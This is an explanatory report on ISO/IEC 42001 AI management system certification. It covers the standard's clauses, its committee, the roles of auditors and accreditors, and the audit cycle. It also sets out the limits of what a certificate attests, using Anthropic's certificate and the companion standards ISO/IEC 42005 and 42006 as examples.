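# What ISO/IEC 42001 certification attests: the case made by its standards committee and auditors

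## What is ISO/IEC 42001, and who writes, audits and accredits it?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies that write voluntary technical standards, published it on 18 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). Organisations of any size or industry that develop, provide or use AI systems can adopt it, and can then hire an outside firm to audit their work and issue a certificate. *ISO 42001* (2025), an article by the auditing firm Schellman, lists model providers, cloud platforms, advertising technology companies and law firms among those that have sought a certificate or are considering one. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold a certificate.

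### Management systems and product limits

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and reviews that an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. Older standards for such systems include ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI.

The logic they share is a loop called plan-do-check-act. The steps, as BSI's *How management system standards can help your business* lays them out for small firms, are to decide what should happen, carry it out, see how it is going, and use the lessons in the next round. (BSI is the British Standards Institution, which also sells audits.)

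Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company identifies unequal treatment as a risk, decides how large a gap in selection rates between men and women it will tolerate, and chooses ways to stay within that limit. It then runs the software, measures the gap, audits its own procedures and corrects whatever went wrong. An outside auditor checks that the company does these things. A product standard, by contrast, might cap the gap at a stated figure and specify a laboratory test that the software would pass or fail. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such figure, so two competitors could settle on different gaps and both conform, provided each had taken account of the law that applies to it.

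ISO distinguishes testing from certification. Its *Conformity assessment* defines testing as determining the characteristics of an object or product, usually in a laboratory, and certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 certification applies to a management system. The text of ISO 9001, as reproduced by ANAB, the American accreditation body, describes its own system requirements as "complementary to requirements for products and services", so ISO has not presented management system standards as a replacement for product rules.

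An auditor can certify an organization only against a standard that contains requirements. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* classes management-system standards with requirements as Type A and those with only guidance as Type B. ISO lists 42001 as Type A.

### Inside the standard

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and take up about a dozen pages. The text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), uses the same clause numbers and titles as the related standards for quality and security, so that a company can run one combined system and have it audited all at once.

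Clauses 4 to 6 cover planning. Clause 4 requires the organisation to identify the external and internal issues that affect its AI work, such as law, competitors and contracts. It must also identify the parties with a stake in that work, decide which of their requirements it will address, determine its own role and set the scope of the management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also make someone responsible for conformity.

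Clause 6 is the longest and contains most of what is specific to AI. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then sets up a process for assessing the possible consequences of each risk for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimating a realistic likelihood where possible, and comparing the result with the criteria. Repeated assessments must give consistent and comparable results. The organisation must also document, in a separate AI system impact assessment, how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society through both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

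The remaining clauses follow the loop. Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence, communication and record-keeping. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out the assessments and treatments it planned under clause 6. Clause 9 requires monitoring, an internal audit and a management review, and clause 10 requires corrective action, which means removing the cause of a failure so that it does not happen again.

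Annex A, which follows the clauses, lists 38 controls under nine objectives, by Schellman's count. A control is any measure, such as a policy, procedure or technical device, that maintains or modifies a risk. A note in the definitions adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." Establishing an AI policy falls under one objective, and defining who does what falls under another. Other controls deal with data and with the life cycle of AI systems. Annex B gives some 25 pages of advice on implementing the controls, roughly twice the length of the requirements.

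The standard does not require a company to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A, although Schellman describes compliance with them as part of the certification requirements. The organisation first chooses how to treat each risk and determines which controls it needs to do so. It then compares its list with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary control, and adds its own where Annex A falls short. It records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies, which it leaves out, and why. It may leave out a control if, for example, the risk assessment did not show a need for it and no outside rule requires it. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

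Much therefore depends on the organisation's own choices, and scope is probably the biggest. Under clause 4.3, the organisation sets the boundaries of its management system. If it is part of a larger entity, a note to the standard's definitions limits "organization" to the part in scope and "top management" to the people who run that part. On this reading, one division of a conglomerate could conform without the group's board signing anything.

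The organisation also determines its role for each AI system. It may be a provider, a producer (which includes developers), a customer, a partner that supplies data, or several of these at once. The role can change which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. For example, a company that only uses a chatbot has to demonstrate less than the company that trained it.

The organisation also sets its own risk criteria. A note to clause 6.1.1 goes further and lets each organisation adopt an understanding of risk that suits its context.

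A company still has to write down the scope, consider legal requirements and the expectations of interested parties, and look at harm to people outside the company as well as to itself. But the standard sets no number that an auditor could use to judge the company's criteria too lax.

### The committee that writes it

The subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) wrote ISO/IEC 42001. It covers artificial intelligence within the joint committee through which ISO and IEC handle information technology. The joint committee resolved to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, and its parent organisations finished ratifying its creation that May, so sources date its founding to either 2017 or 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. Wael William Diab has chaired SC 42 from the start, and ISO lists the current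 term as ending at the end of 2027.

The members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 are national standards bodies. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which covers the year to September 2025, lists 49 participating members and 26 observers, about 15% more than a year earlier, and over 800 individual experts. By then the committee had published 40 documents, including 42001, and had 61 projects under way, 17 of them new. These range from data quality and bias to the testing of AI systems.

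ISO/IEC 42001 was fairly slow to develop. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a history by the committee responsible, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, records an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approval of a justification study in April 2020 and approval of the project plan that October. Publication took another three years. National bodies reissue the text under their own numbers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the original, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of the text, which is now also a European standard.

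### Auditors and accreditors

Neither SC 42 nor ISO audits anyone. ISO states on its certification page that it does not certify or issue certificates, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" has a certificate from another organization. ISO also states there that it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification.

Certification bodies, such as BSI and Schellman, audit organisations against a standard and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. They include UKAS in the United Kingdom, ANAB in the United States and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. Their international organisation is the Global Accreditation Cooperation, which took over from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) on 1 January 2026, when the IAF's website, including *Resources for Conformity Assessment*, became an archive.

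Accreditors also work from standards. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* names ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to anyone who certifies any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for those who certify AI management systems. According to Schellman, the accreditation body reviews the certification firm's procedures and the competence of its audit teams, observes a real audit (a "witness audit"), and repeats all of this every year.

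Accreditation is optional, however, so both accredited and unaccredited certificates are on the market. ISO recommends that customers check for accreditation but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Schellman complains of an organisation that claimed to be the first certified against 42001 before the final draft was out, and BSI (2025) wrote of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. Both firms sell accredited certification, so they have an interest in saying this. A reader who sees a 42001 certificate should still find out who issued it and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer.

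Writing, auditing and accrediting are separate jobs, but the organisations behind them overlap. ANSI runs the SC 42 secretariat, and ANAB is the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Two leaders of SC 42's joint group on AI testing came to their posts through BSI, the British member body. BSI's commercial side sells the standard, training in it, a pre-certification assessment and the certification, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The TIC Council, a trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, has liaison status with the committee, but so do Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. UKAS says accreditation confirms impartiality, competence and a consistent approach.

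### One certification cycle

*What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an audit from the auditor's side. Tamura is a manager at Schellman, so the durations it gives reflect one firm's practice.

The company starts on its own by defining its role and scope, writing its policies, and carrying out the risk and impact assessments it will use to choose its controls. It can also pay for an optional trial run, called a readiness assessment.

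The formal audit begins with stage 1, a review of whether the company is ready for the main audit. Over one or two days, the auditors talk to the people in charge and read documents including the scope, policies, assessment methods and Statement of Applicability. They check whether the system's design, as documented, meets the standard. They report weak points as "areas of concern", which the company can fix before they become formal findings. The next stage usually follows four to twelve weeks later. If the gap exceeds six months, the company may have to repeat stage 1.

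Stage 2 tests whether the system works in practice. The auditors interview staff, collect evidence that the controls operate, and examine the company's internal audit, management review and corrective actions. Tamura estimates that this takes three to nine days or more, while Schellman's other article gives one to three weeks, depending on scope. Any requirement the company fails to meet is a nonconformity, which the company must address before it receives the certificate. The audit team recommends whether to certify the company, and the certification body then makes the formal decision.

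The certificate is valid for three years. In the second and third years, the auditors return for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third of the time of the first one. They concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and check a sample of the in-scope Annex A controls. A full recertification audit then starts the next three-year cycle. By Tamura's figures, the first certification audit takes roughly four to eleven days, sometimes more, and each yearly surveillance audit takes two to five. For AI systems that change every few months, much of what happens between visits is covered only by the company's own internal checks.

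### Timeline

- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB opens an accreditation programme for it the following month, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*.
- September 2024: Schellman (2024) announces the first ANAB accreditation for 42001.
- December 2024: BSI (2024) announces accreditation by the Dutch RvA.
- May 2025: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42005, guidance on AI system impact assessments.
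- July 2025: they publish ISO/IEC 42006, the requirements for certification bodies.
- November 2025: BSI announces the first UKAS accreditation for 42001.
- March 2026: BSI (2026) adds accreditation by ANAB.

UKAS had accredited BSI to certify AI management systems by 17 November 2025, the date of BSI's own announcement. Some sources put the accreditation in January 2026, probably because of BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), a trade-association post of 27 January that repeats UKAS's undated notice almost word for word.

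Each "first" in these announcements means first with one accreditor. Schellman received its American accreditation, from ANAB, more than a year before BSI received its British one. Schellman's ANAB accreditation and BSI's Dutch one both predate the publication of 42006, so the firms that issued the earliest accredited certificates had qualified before the AI-specific rules for auditors were final. UKAS took longer and ran a pilot, naming seven certification bodies in a first group, including BSI and Schellman, with 12 more to follow. The pilot has ended, and UKAS's ordinary assessment teams now handle applications.

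## What do the committee and the auditors say a certificate shows?

SC 42 defends ISO/IEC 42001 mostly by appealing to confidence and adoption. The auditors, who sign the certificates, are more specific about what they check, and the explicit disclaimers come from them.

When the standard came out, SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, said in a statement carried by the trade outlet PHCPPros that it would make certification possible, "increase consumer confidence in AI systems" and enable "broad responsible adoption". Diab described the standard as a proven management-systems approach adapted to AI, and expected it to help society benefit from AI while addressing ethical concerns. An auditor examines an organisation, yet Diab expects consumers to gain confidence in its AI systems. That may be reasonable, much as diners trust a kitchen that passes its hygiene inspections, but Diab did not explain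 the connection or qualify it.

The committee's plans give 42001 a smaller role. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes a "holistic ecosystem approach". The committee starts from how people use a technology, considers business, regulatory and ethical needs alongside technical capability, and turns these into technical requirements. It then publishes general standards that other groups can build on. It lists management system standards, such as 42001, among these foundations, along with terminology, use cases, application guidance, frameworks and reference architectures. The committee has also set up a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, to work on assessment schemes for AI systems, which suggests that it does not think 42001 already covers them.

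### What certification demonstrates

The formal basis is ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general certification rules that ISO/IEC supplemented with 42006. According to ISO, certification independently demonstrates three things about a management system:

- It conforms to specified requirements.
- It is capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives.
- The organisation has implemented it effectively.

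The organisation sets the policy and objectives in the second item itself. Suppose the hiring-software company sets its limit at ten percentage points. A certificate is then some evidence that the company can keep the gap between men and women below that, but not that ten points is fair. Certification still tests more than paperwork, because a company that kept missing its own target would have trouble showing that its system worked.

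The product does enter the audit indirectly. ISO classes a nonconformity as major rather than minor if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and one of its examples is significant doubt that products or services will meet specified requirements. An auditor would therefore have grounds to raise a major nonconformity if a developer kept releasing models that had failed its own tests. But the auditor needs an existing requirement, set by the law, a contract or the company itself.

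ISO also limits what anyone should expect of the auditor. The client, not the certification body, is responsible for achieving the intended results. Every audit relies on sampling, so it cannot guarantee full conformity even with the management requirements. ISO includes consumers and the public among those whose confidence matters, but it means confidence that "a management system fulfils specified requirements". Diab goes further by extending that confidence to AI systems.

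### What the auditors disclaim

Schellman has given the fullest account of the limits. Danny Manimbo, who leads the firm's AI and ISO services, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches" and does not resolve every policy question about AI.

Manimbo's case for certifying the management system anyway depends on the claim that many AI failures come from organisational weaknesses as well as from algorithms. These weaknesses include unclear accountability, thin oversight, gaps in data governance, and monitoring that stops after launch. If that is right, an audit of the organisation addresses a real source of harm. The claim is plausible, but Manimbo cites no incidents or figures for it, and it leaves open how often a model causes harm even though its developer followed every procedure.

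Manimbo lists mostly modest benefits. A certified company can point to practices that an outsider has checked, instead of only making general claims about responsible AI. It also has evidence of due diligence and reasonable care. Both benefits are easier to defend than a claim that the company's AI is safe.

Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, tell clients they will be certifying "a very explicit scope", which includes the client's role, the context and function that the AI supports, and the names of the AI systems and components covered. In the other article, Manimbo tells organisations they can scope their certification "as they see fit". The two statements are compatible because the client chooses the scope and then has to state it explicitly, though this helps only readers who look it up.

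The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, published by an industry group, says that auditors assess the management system and that the "organisation" can be a single department. It adds that a newly formed company might obtain certification before it is fully operational, if it has evidence that its policies, procedures and governance structures are in place. That is hard to reconcile with effective implementation, the third item on ISO's list, and with a stage 2 audit, which tests whether controls work in practice. Perhaps a young company could have enough of its system running for an auditor to sample. Even so, a buyer should not take a certificate as proof of a long operating record.

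The German certification body DQS likewise says that it assesses conformity and does not design or run the client's system. ISO/IEC 42006 supports this separation by banning certain consulting for certification clients, a rule reproduced in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). DQS also says that certification is not formally equivalent to compliance with the EU AI Act.

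BSI makes the legal point more broadly in its sales leaflet *Establishing Clear AI Governance and Accountability*, writing that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". But it argues that the standard supplies the foundation most regulations expect, including documented risk assessments, defined controls and human oversight.

The disclaimers from BSI and DQS are about the law, and only Manimbo's concerns what an AI system produces. It implies, but doesn't state, that a company could hold a valid certificate and still release an unsafe model.

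### Rules on marks and claims

The general rules also restrict how companies advertise a certificate. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, goes through the rules clause by clause.

A certification body must not allow its management system mark on products or packaging, or in any other use that people could interpret as "denoting product conformity". A client may put a written statement on packaging or in the accompanying information. The statement must identify the client, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, and must not imply that the product, process or service is certified. By contract, the client agrees not to make misleading statements about its certification or imply that it applies to activities outside the scope. If the client breaks these rules, the certification body must act, and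 can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach or go to court.

European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* (2024) quotes the underlying clause, which allows no ambiguity "as to what has been certified". Under that clause, a company may say that its AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but not that its chatbot is. A chatbot has no packaging, so the closest equivalents are probably its login screen, product page and documentation. The ban on other uses of the mark that suggest product conformity seems to cover a badge placed there.

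Certification bodies pass these rules on to their clients. BSI's logo guidelines (2025) reserve a logo with the word "Certified" for management systems and the Kitemark for certified products. For a Kitemark, unlike a management system certificate, BSI evaluates the product itself and keeps testing physical samples after awarding the certificate. BSI's web page *Management System Standard Certification* also states that the management system mark "shall not be used on products". Amtivo, which certifies companies in Ireland, tells its clients that ISO certification covers their management systems, not their products, and does not mean Amtivo endorses them.

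### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the frontier developers that hold a certificate. It announced the accredited certification of its AI management system on 13 January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman issued the certificate under its accreditation from ANAB. The announcement contains no scope statement, expiry date or list of models, and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register also lists the certification, without a scope, in *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). The date given there, 21 October 2025, is that of the entry, not the audit.

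Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued to Microsoft for information security, gives an idea of the form an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may take. The 21-page document lists an issue date, an original registration date, an expiry date and a version number. In it, Schellman certifies that Microsoft "operates an Information Security Management System that conforms to" the standard, and sets out the scope. The certificate had reached version 14A by May 2024, so anyone relying on such a certificate needs the current version.

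The table takes the usual lines of a certificate and sets out what the public facts about Anthropic's support.

| Line | Public facts | A reader may infer | A reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Anthropic | Anthropic runs an AI management system | Every team belongs to it, or Anthropic's customers share the certification |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The auditors found enough evidence that the system meets the requirements | Claude passed a safety test |
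| Issuer | Schellman Compliance, LLC | An outside firm carried out the audit and made the decision | Schellman endorses Claude |
| Accreditation | ANAB | An accreditation body oversees Schellman's work | ANAB certified Anthropic |
| Dates | Announced 13 January 2025 | On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate expires around the start of 2028 | The certificate is still valid today, or the auditors examined each later model |
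| Scope | Not in the announcement | The certificate sets a boundary | Work outside that boundary meets the standard |
| AI systems | None named in the announcement | The certificate's scope determines which systems it covers | It covers every Claude model and product |

Anthropic lists the certification on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and sends users of the free and personal plans to a different page. The consumer app may therefore be outside the certified scope, but the help page does not define that scope, so only the certificate can confirm this.

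Anthropic calls the certification independent validation that it has implemented a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is close to what ISO says a certificate demonstrates. Anthropic then lists rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has a process for such testing, but it does not show how any model performed. The announcement also refers to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for governing risk, but this does not mean that Schellman judged whether that policy is strict enough. In another document, Anthropic lists pre-deployment testing and external certifications as separate items and says, more precisely, that the certifications validate its "risk frameworks".

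Other companies' certificates show how much the scope matters. A-LIGN (2025) certified that Automation Anywhere, a software company, "has a Management System according to ISO/IEC 42001" for a scope that includes its own models and other firms' language models, accessed through services such as Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex. The certificate covers how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those models and does not certify OpenAI or Google.

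Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the same distinction for its customers. In its *ISO 42001 FAQs*, AWS says that its certification covers its AI management process for specified services, and that customers do not become certified by association. AWS named four services in November 2024 (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe) and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. That result applies to the management system, and the services could still have made many mistakes during the year. Oracle holds certification for several AI management systems covering different services, so a customer who knows only that Oracle is certified can't tell which services are covered.

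Under the general rules, a certification body must disclose on request whether a certificate is valid, which standard it refers to and what its scope is, though it may limit access in exceptional cases such as security. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* also points to a public directory of the firm's clients and their status. The rest of what the auditors learn about a client is normally confidential, so an outsider can usually find out what Schellman audited at Anthropic but not any weaknesses it found.

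### The sales material

The auditors are less careful in their advertising than in their disclaimers. In April 2026, BSI (2026) announced that WPH Digital, a Singapore consultancy, had achieved "BSI AI certification". The release described 42001 as a framework designed to ensure "the safe, responsible and trustworthy use of AI". A BSI managing director added that, by aligning with the standard, the client was "ensuring AI is deployed safely, responsibly and at scale". This last claim is the hardest to defend, because it goes beyond how the company is organised to how its AI behaves. The release mentions the management system but has no disclaimer.

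An earlier release also blurs what is being certified. When it announced 42006 in July 2025, BSI (2025) called it "dedicated to AI system certification", although 42006 covers the certification of AI *management* systems, as BSI correctly says elsewhere in the same release. Leaving out "management" might be a slip, but BSI also cites research in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. A 42001 audit does not validate tools.

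BSI sometimes describes the certificate accurately. In the subtitle of an older brochure, *AI management system certification ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), it offers independent certification that a client is "aligned to the global standard for managing AI development".

BSI is not alone in overselling. Tamura, of Schellman, presents the standard as a way to "ensure AI is used in a transparent, safe, and human-centric manner", which is a much stronger claim than Manimbo's. Schellman's sales page makes the more guarded claim that certification can reassure stakeholders that a client is addressing concerns about AI. Even two staff members at an accreditor, ANSI's National Accreditation Board, call the standard "a true guiding light", though they correctly define accredited certification as verification of a company's internal management system.

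IAS's slides include a requirement that a certification body's advertising be accurate and not misleading. Most of the phrases above describe what the standard is meant to achieve, so a certification body could probably defend them. "BSI AI certification" and "AI system certification" come closer to breaking this rule, because a reader could take either to mean that someone had certified the AI.

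Whether buyers see the disclaimers depends on what they are buying. A company shopping for an audit can find them fairly easily. BSI includes its legal disclaimer in its sales leaflet, although it also promises "independently verified evidence of responsible AI practices" there. DQS answers the question about the AI Act in its FAQ, and Manimbo's remarks are in an explanatory article.

A customer of the certified company is more likely to see a press release or a registry entry, and the examples from BSI, Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance carry no comparable warning. The registry entry states that the standard exists "to ensure the responsible, ethical, and effective use of AI", directly under Anthropic's name and with no scope beside it.

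A certification body could state on a 42001 certificate that it gives no assurance about how well AI systems perform. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024), issued to AWS under a Singaporean cloud-security standard, has a similar notice disclaiming any assurance about how well the certified organisation performs.

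## What do the companion standards on impact assessment and auditing add?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect people, but leaves most of the method open. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes a shared vocabulary for AI audits, points out that the Annex A controls call for an impact assessment without listing any categories of risk. SC 42 published guidance on doing the assessment, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025, and rules for the firms that audit AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, in July.

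### Assessing an AI system's impact

The scope clause of BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the British edition of the standard, offers "guidance" and sets no requirements, so no certification body can certify anyone against it. If a client ignores 42005 but meets the impact assessment requirement in 42001 some other way, the auditor has no nonconformity to report. The law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, uses "must" and "required" throughout, which makes the standard sound stricter than it is.

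The guidance in 42005 may still influence audits. One of its annexes maps its advice to the requirements of 42001, and under 42006, every audit team is expected to include someone who knows 42005.

The organisation first chooses the life-cycle stages at which to carry out an assessment, according to the marked-up final draft that ISO (2025) circulated in January, which may differ from the published text. It should also consider a new assessment when something important changes, such as the system's intended use, users, data or performance, or the law, and should finish that assessment before making the change. To save effort, it can do a short assessment first and a full one only for "high-risk" systems, if it defines that term in writing.

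An impact assessment can cover a whole system or one component that users can work with directly. Under the draft, the organisation should decide who sets the scope, provides resources, talks to interested parties, and handles approvals and escalations, taking into account people's experience and access to information. The draft lists researchers, sales staff, lawyers and labour representatives among those who might contribute.

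The organisation then sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The draft defines a sensitive use as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies, and a restricted use as one constrained by laws, company policies or contracts. According to CMS, the organisation should base its thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and document what happens when a use crosses a threshold, such as escalation or further review.

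The assessment itself covers benefits as well as harms. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), an identical edition, has eight headings for them:

- accountability
- transparency
- fairness and discrimination
- privacy
- reliability
- safety
- explainability
- environmental impact

Separate headings cover system failure, foreseeable misuse, and measures to address harms and benefits. CMS adds that the organisation should judge how large and how likely each impact is.

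The last steps are recording, approval and review. According to CMS, the organisation decides how to report the results internally and externally while protecting sensitive information. It also decides who signs off, when it needs outside validation, and how to keep the assessment up to date.

The draft's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse may leave out some crimes. It covers use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The committee adapted this wording from an older ISO/IEC guide on safety, and it fits ordinary product misuse, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb, better than it fits crime. A fraudster who signs up for a public chatbot is arguably an intended user, but a spy who steals the model's weights is not. A careful developer can still record the theft under unintended use, which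 the draft defines more broadly as any use for which the system is not designed.

### An invented example

Larkfield, a fictional developer, is about to release a general-purpose model that writes and corrects code. Larkfield gives the model 100 programs with known security flaws, and it produces a working attack on 31 of them. The previous model managed 12. Under Larkfield's rules, any model that scores above 25 goes to a release committee. The committee approves the release on condition that Larkfield checks the identity of heavy users and blocks requests that look like attacks.

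| Step | What 42005 prompts Larkfield to record | What an auditor can check | What Larkfield decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The jump in performance and the new assessment it led to | Whether Larkfield finished the assessment before the release | Which changes call for a new assessment |
| Sensitive use | The threshold of 25, the score of 31 and the escalation | Whether the threshold predates the test, and whether the committee received the case | Where to set the threshold |
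| Benefits and harms | Faster repairs for defenders, more break-ins at hospitals, and the size and likelihood of each | Whether the estimates follow Larkfield's own method | How to weigh one against the other |
| Misuse | Criminals who sign up under false names or take over customers' accounts | Whether the risk treatment plan deals with them | How much misuse to tolerate |
| Approval and review | The committee's decision, its conditions and the next review date | Whether the members had authority, and whether the identity checks and filter are running | Whether to release the model |

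An auditor could find faults here, such as if Larkfield had released the model a week before the committee met or never switched on the filter. Under 42006, one objective of the audit is to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls, based on its risk assessment. If Larkfield rated criminal misuse as severe but listed no control for it, the auditor would have good grounds for a finding.

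But 42001 does not require the auditor to rerun the 100 programs. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* likewise says that 42001 governs whether an organisation has an impact-assessment procedure, "not what a model does when tested". Larkfield also sets its own risk criteria, including the threshold of 25, so the auditor could not lower that threshold to 10 on personal judgment alone.

### Why auditors needed their own rules

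ISO/IEC 42001 was published about 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006. During that time, certification bodies that wanted accreditation had to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. But that standard has nothing specific to AI, so each certifier and accreditor had to work out what an AI auditor should know.

When it published the British edition of 42006, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Its global digital director, Mark Thirwell, saw the potential for "radically different levels of assessment". BSI pointed to a shortage of qualified auditors and to the hundreds of British firms selling AI assurance, many of which also develop AI. BSI did not cite any cases of bad audits, and it competes with some of these firms. Still, the worry is reasonable, since a buyer can't easily tell a thorough audit from a quick one when both end in the same certificate.

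In April 2026, India's accreditation board, NABCB, made compliance with 42006 a condition of accreditation (*Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*, 2026). Its checklist for applicants reproduces much of the published wording of 42006.

### What 42006 requires of auditors

The general rules already bar certification bodies from offering management system consultancy. The NABCB checklist shows that 42006 spells out what a certifier may not do for its 42001 clients. It may not advise them on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or recommend specific solutions for their AI systems. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may still teach public courses with generic content, and it may visit a client beforehand if the only purpose is to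 settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. Certifiers that sell readiness assessments therefore may not tell clients how to fix the problems they find.

**Competence.** 42006 has a table of the knowledge that certification staff need. In the January 2025 final draft (ISO, 2025), the table covers six areas of knowledge and three jobs: planning the audit and choosing the team, carrying out the audit, and reviewing the report and deciding on certification. The areas are general auditing skills, the relevant standards, the law on AI, AI terms and methods, the client's industry, and the client's own products and processes. Auditors and reviewers need all six, and planners need four. For each area a job requires, the certification body must define the criteria and depth of knowledge, so certifiers have some of the same freedom that 42001 gives their clients.

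The published text is firmer about experience. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI
- at least 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years.

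One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging how a frontier developer manages its risks. The committee's answer, in a note in 42006, is that one person may not have all the necessary skills, so the team can share much of the required knowledge, including machine learning methods, bias and impact assessment. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. For Larkfield, that could mean tracing a hospital break-in back to a missing identity check.

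Team leaders normally need experience in audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three 42001 audits. Few people had done that many in 2025, so three information security audits can count instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. Until about the end of 2027, some team leaders may therefore have trained mainly on security audits.

ISO/IEC 42006 partly limits the client's freedom to choose its scope. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". If the client relies on services outside the scope, such as a shared data centre, its risk assessment must cover the connection. If Larkfield's management system covers its work on the code model, the company could hardly leave out the team that tests the model for cyberattacks. It could probably still leave out its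 work on a different model, because the rule concerns only the AI systems that the management system covers.

Before the audit, the client must also report any relevant information, including source code and raw data, that it cannot show the auditors because it is confidential or sensitive. Under 42006, the certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. This gives the certifier some leverage over a secretive developer, though how much depends on what the certifier considers adequate.

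**Audit time.** A binding annex sets out how to calculate the length of an audit. In the draft, the certifier calculates a base time from the number of people under the organisation's control who are involved in AI life-cycle processes, then adjusts it. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, which also sells certification, describes the same method, with adjustments for the organisation and its AI systems. To count part-time work, Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises companies to add up the hours that staff spend on AI and convert them into full-time equivalents.

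Tamura's estimate of about four to eleven days for a first audit shows roughly what this means at one firm. Headcount is a sensible measure of how many people auditors have to interview and how many records they have to sample, but a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. A team of 40 can build a more dangerous system than a department of 2,000 that uses AI to sort invoices. The adjustments may correct for some of this, since NSAI also considers the system's complexity and the sensitivity of its use. A smaller scope usually means a smaller headcount, so clients have a financial reason to keep the scope narrow.

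An authorised person must sign the certificate. It must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors used, and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. An annex provides a template. The labelling statement is useful but weaker than a plain warning that nobody tested the AI, and a customer who sees only a logo on a website will never read it.

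42006 allows certification of the management system to form part of a wider scheme for certifying AI products, processes or services under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products (ISO, 2025). According to the draft's introduction, such a scheme can reuse the 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate testing. The product scheme would still need its own requirements, and a separate draft, ISO/IEC 42007, covers how to design such a scheme.

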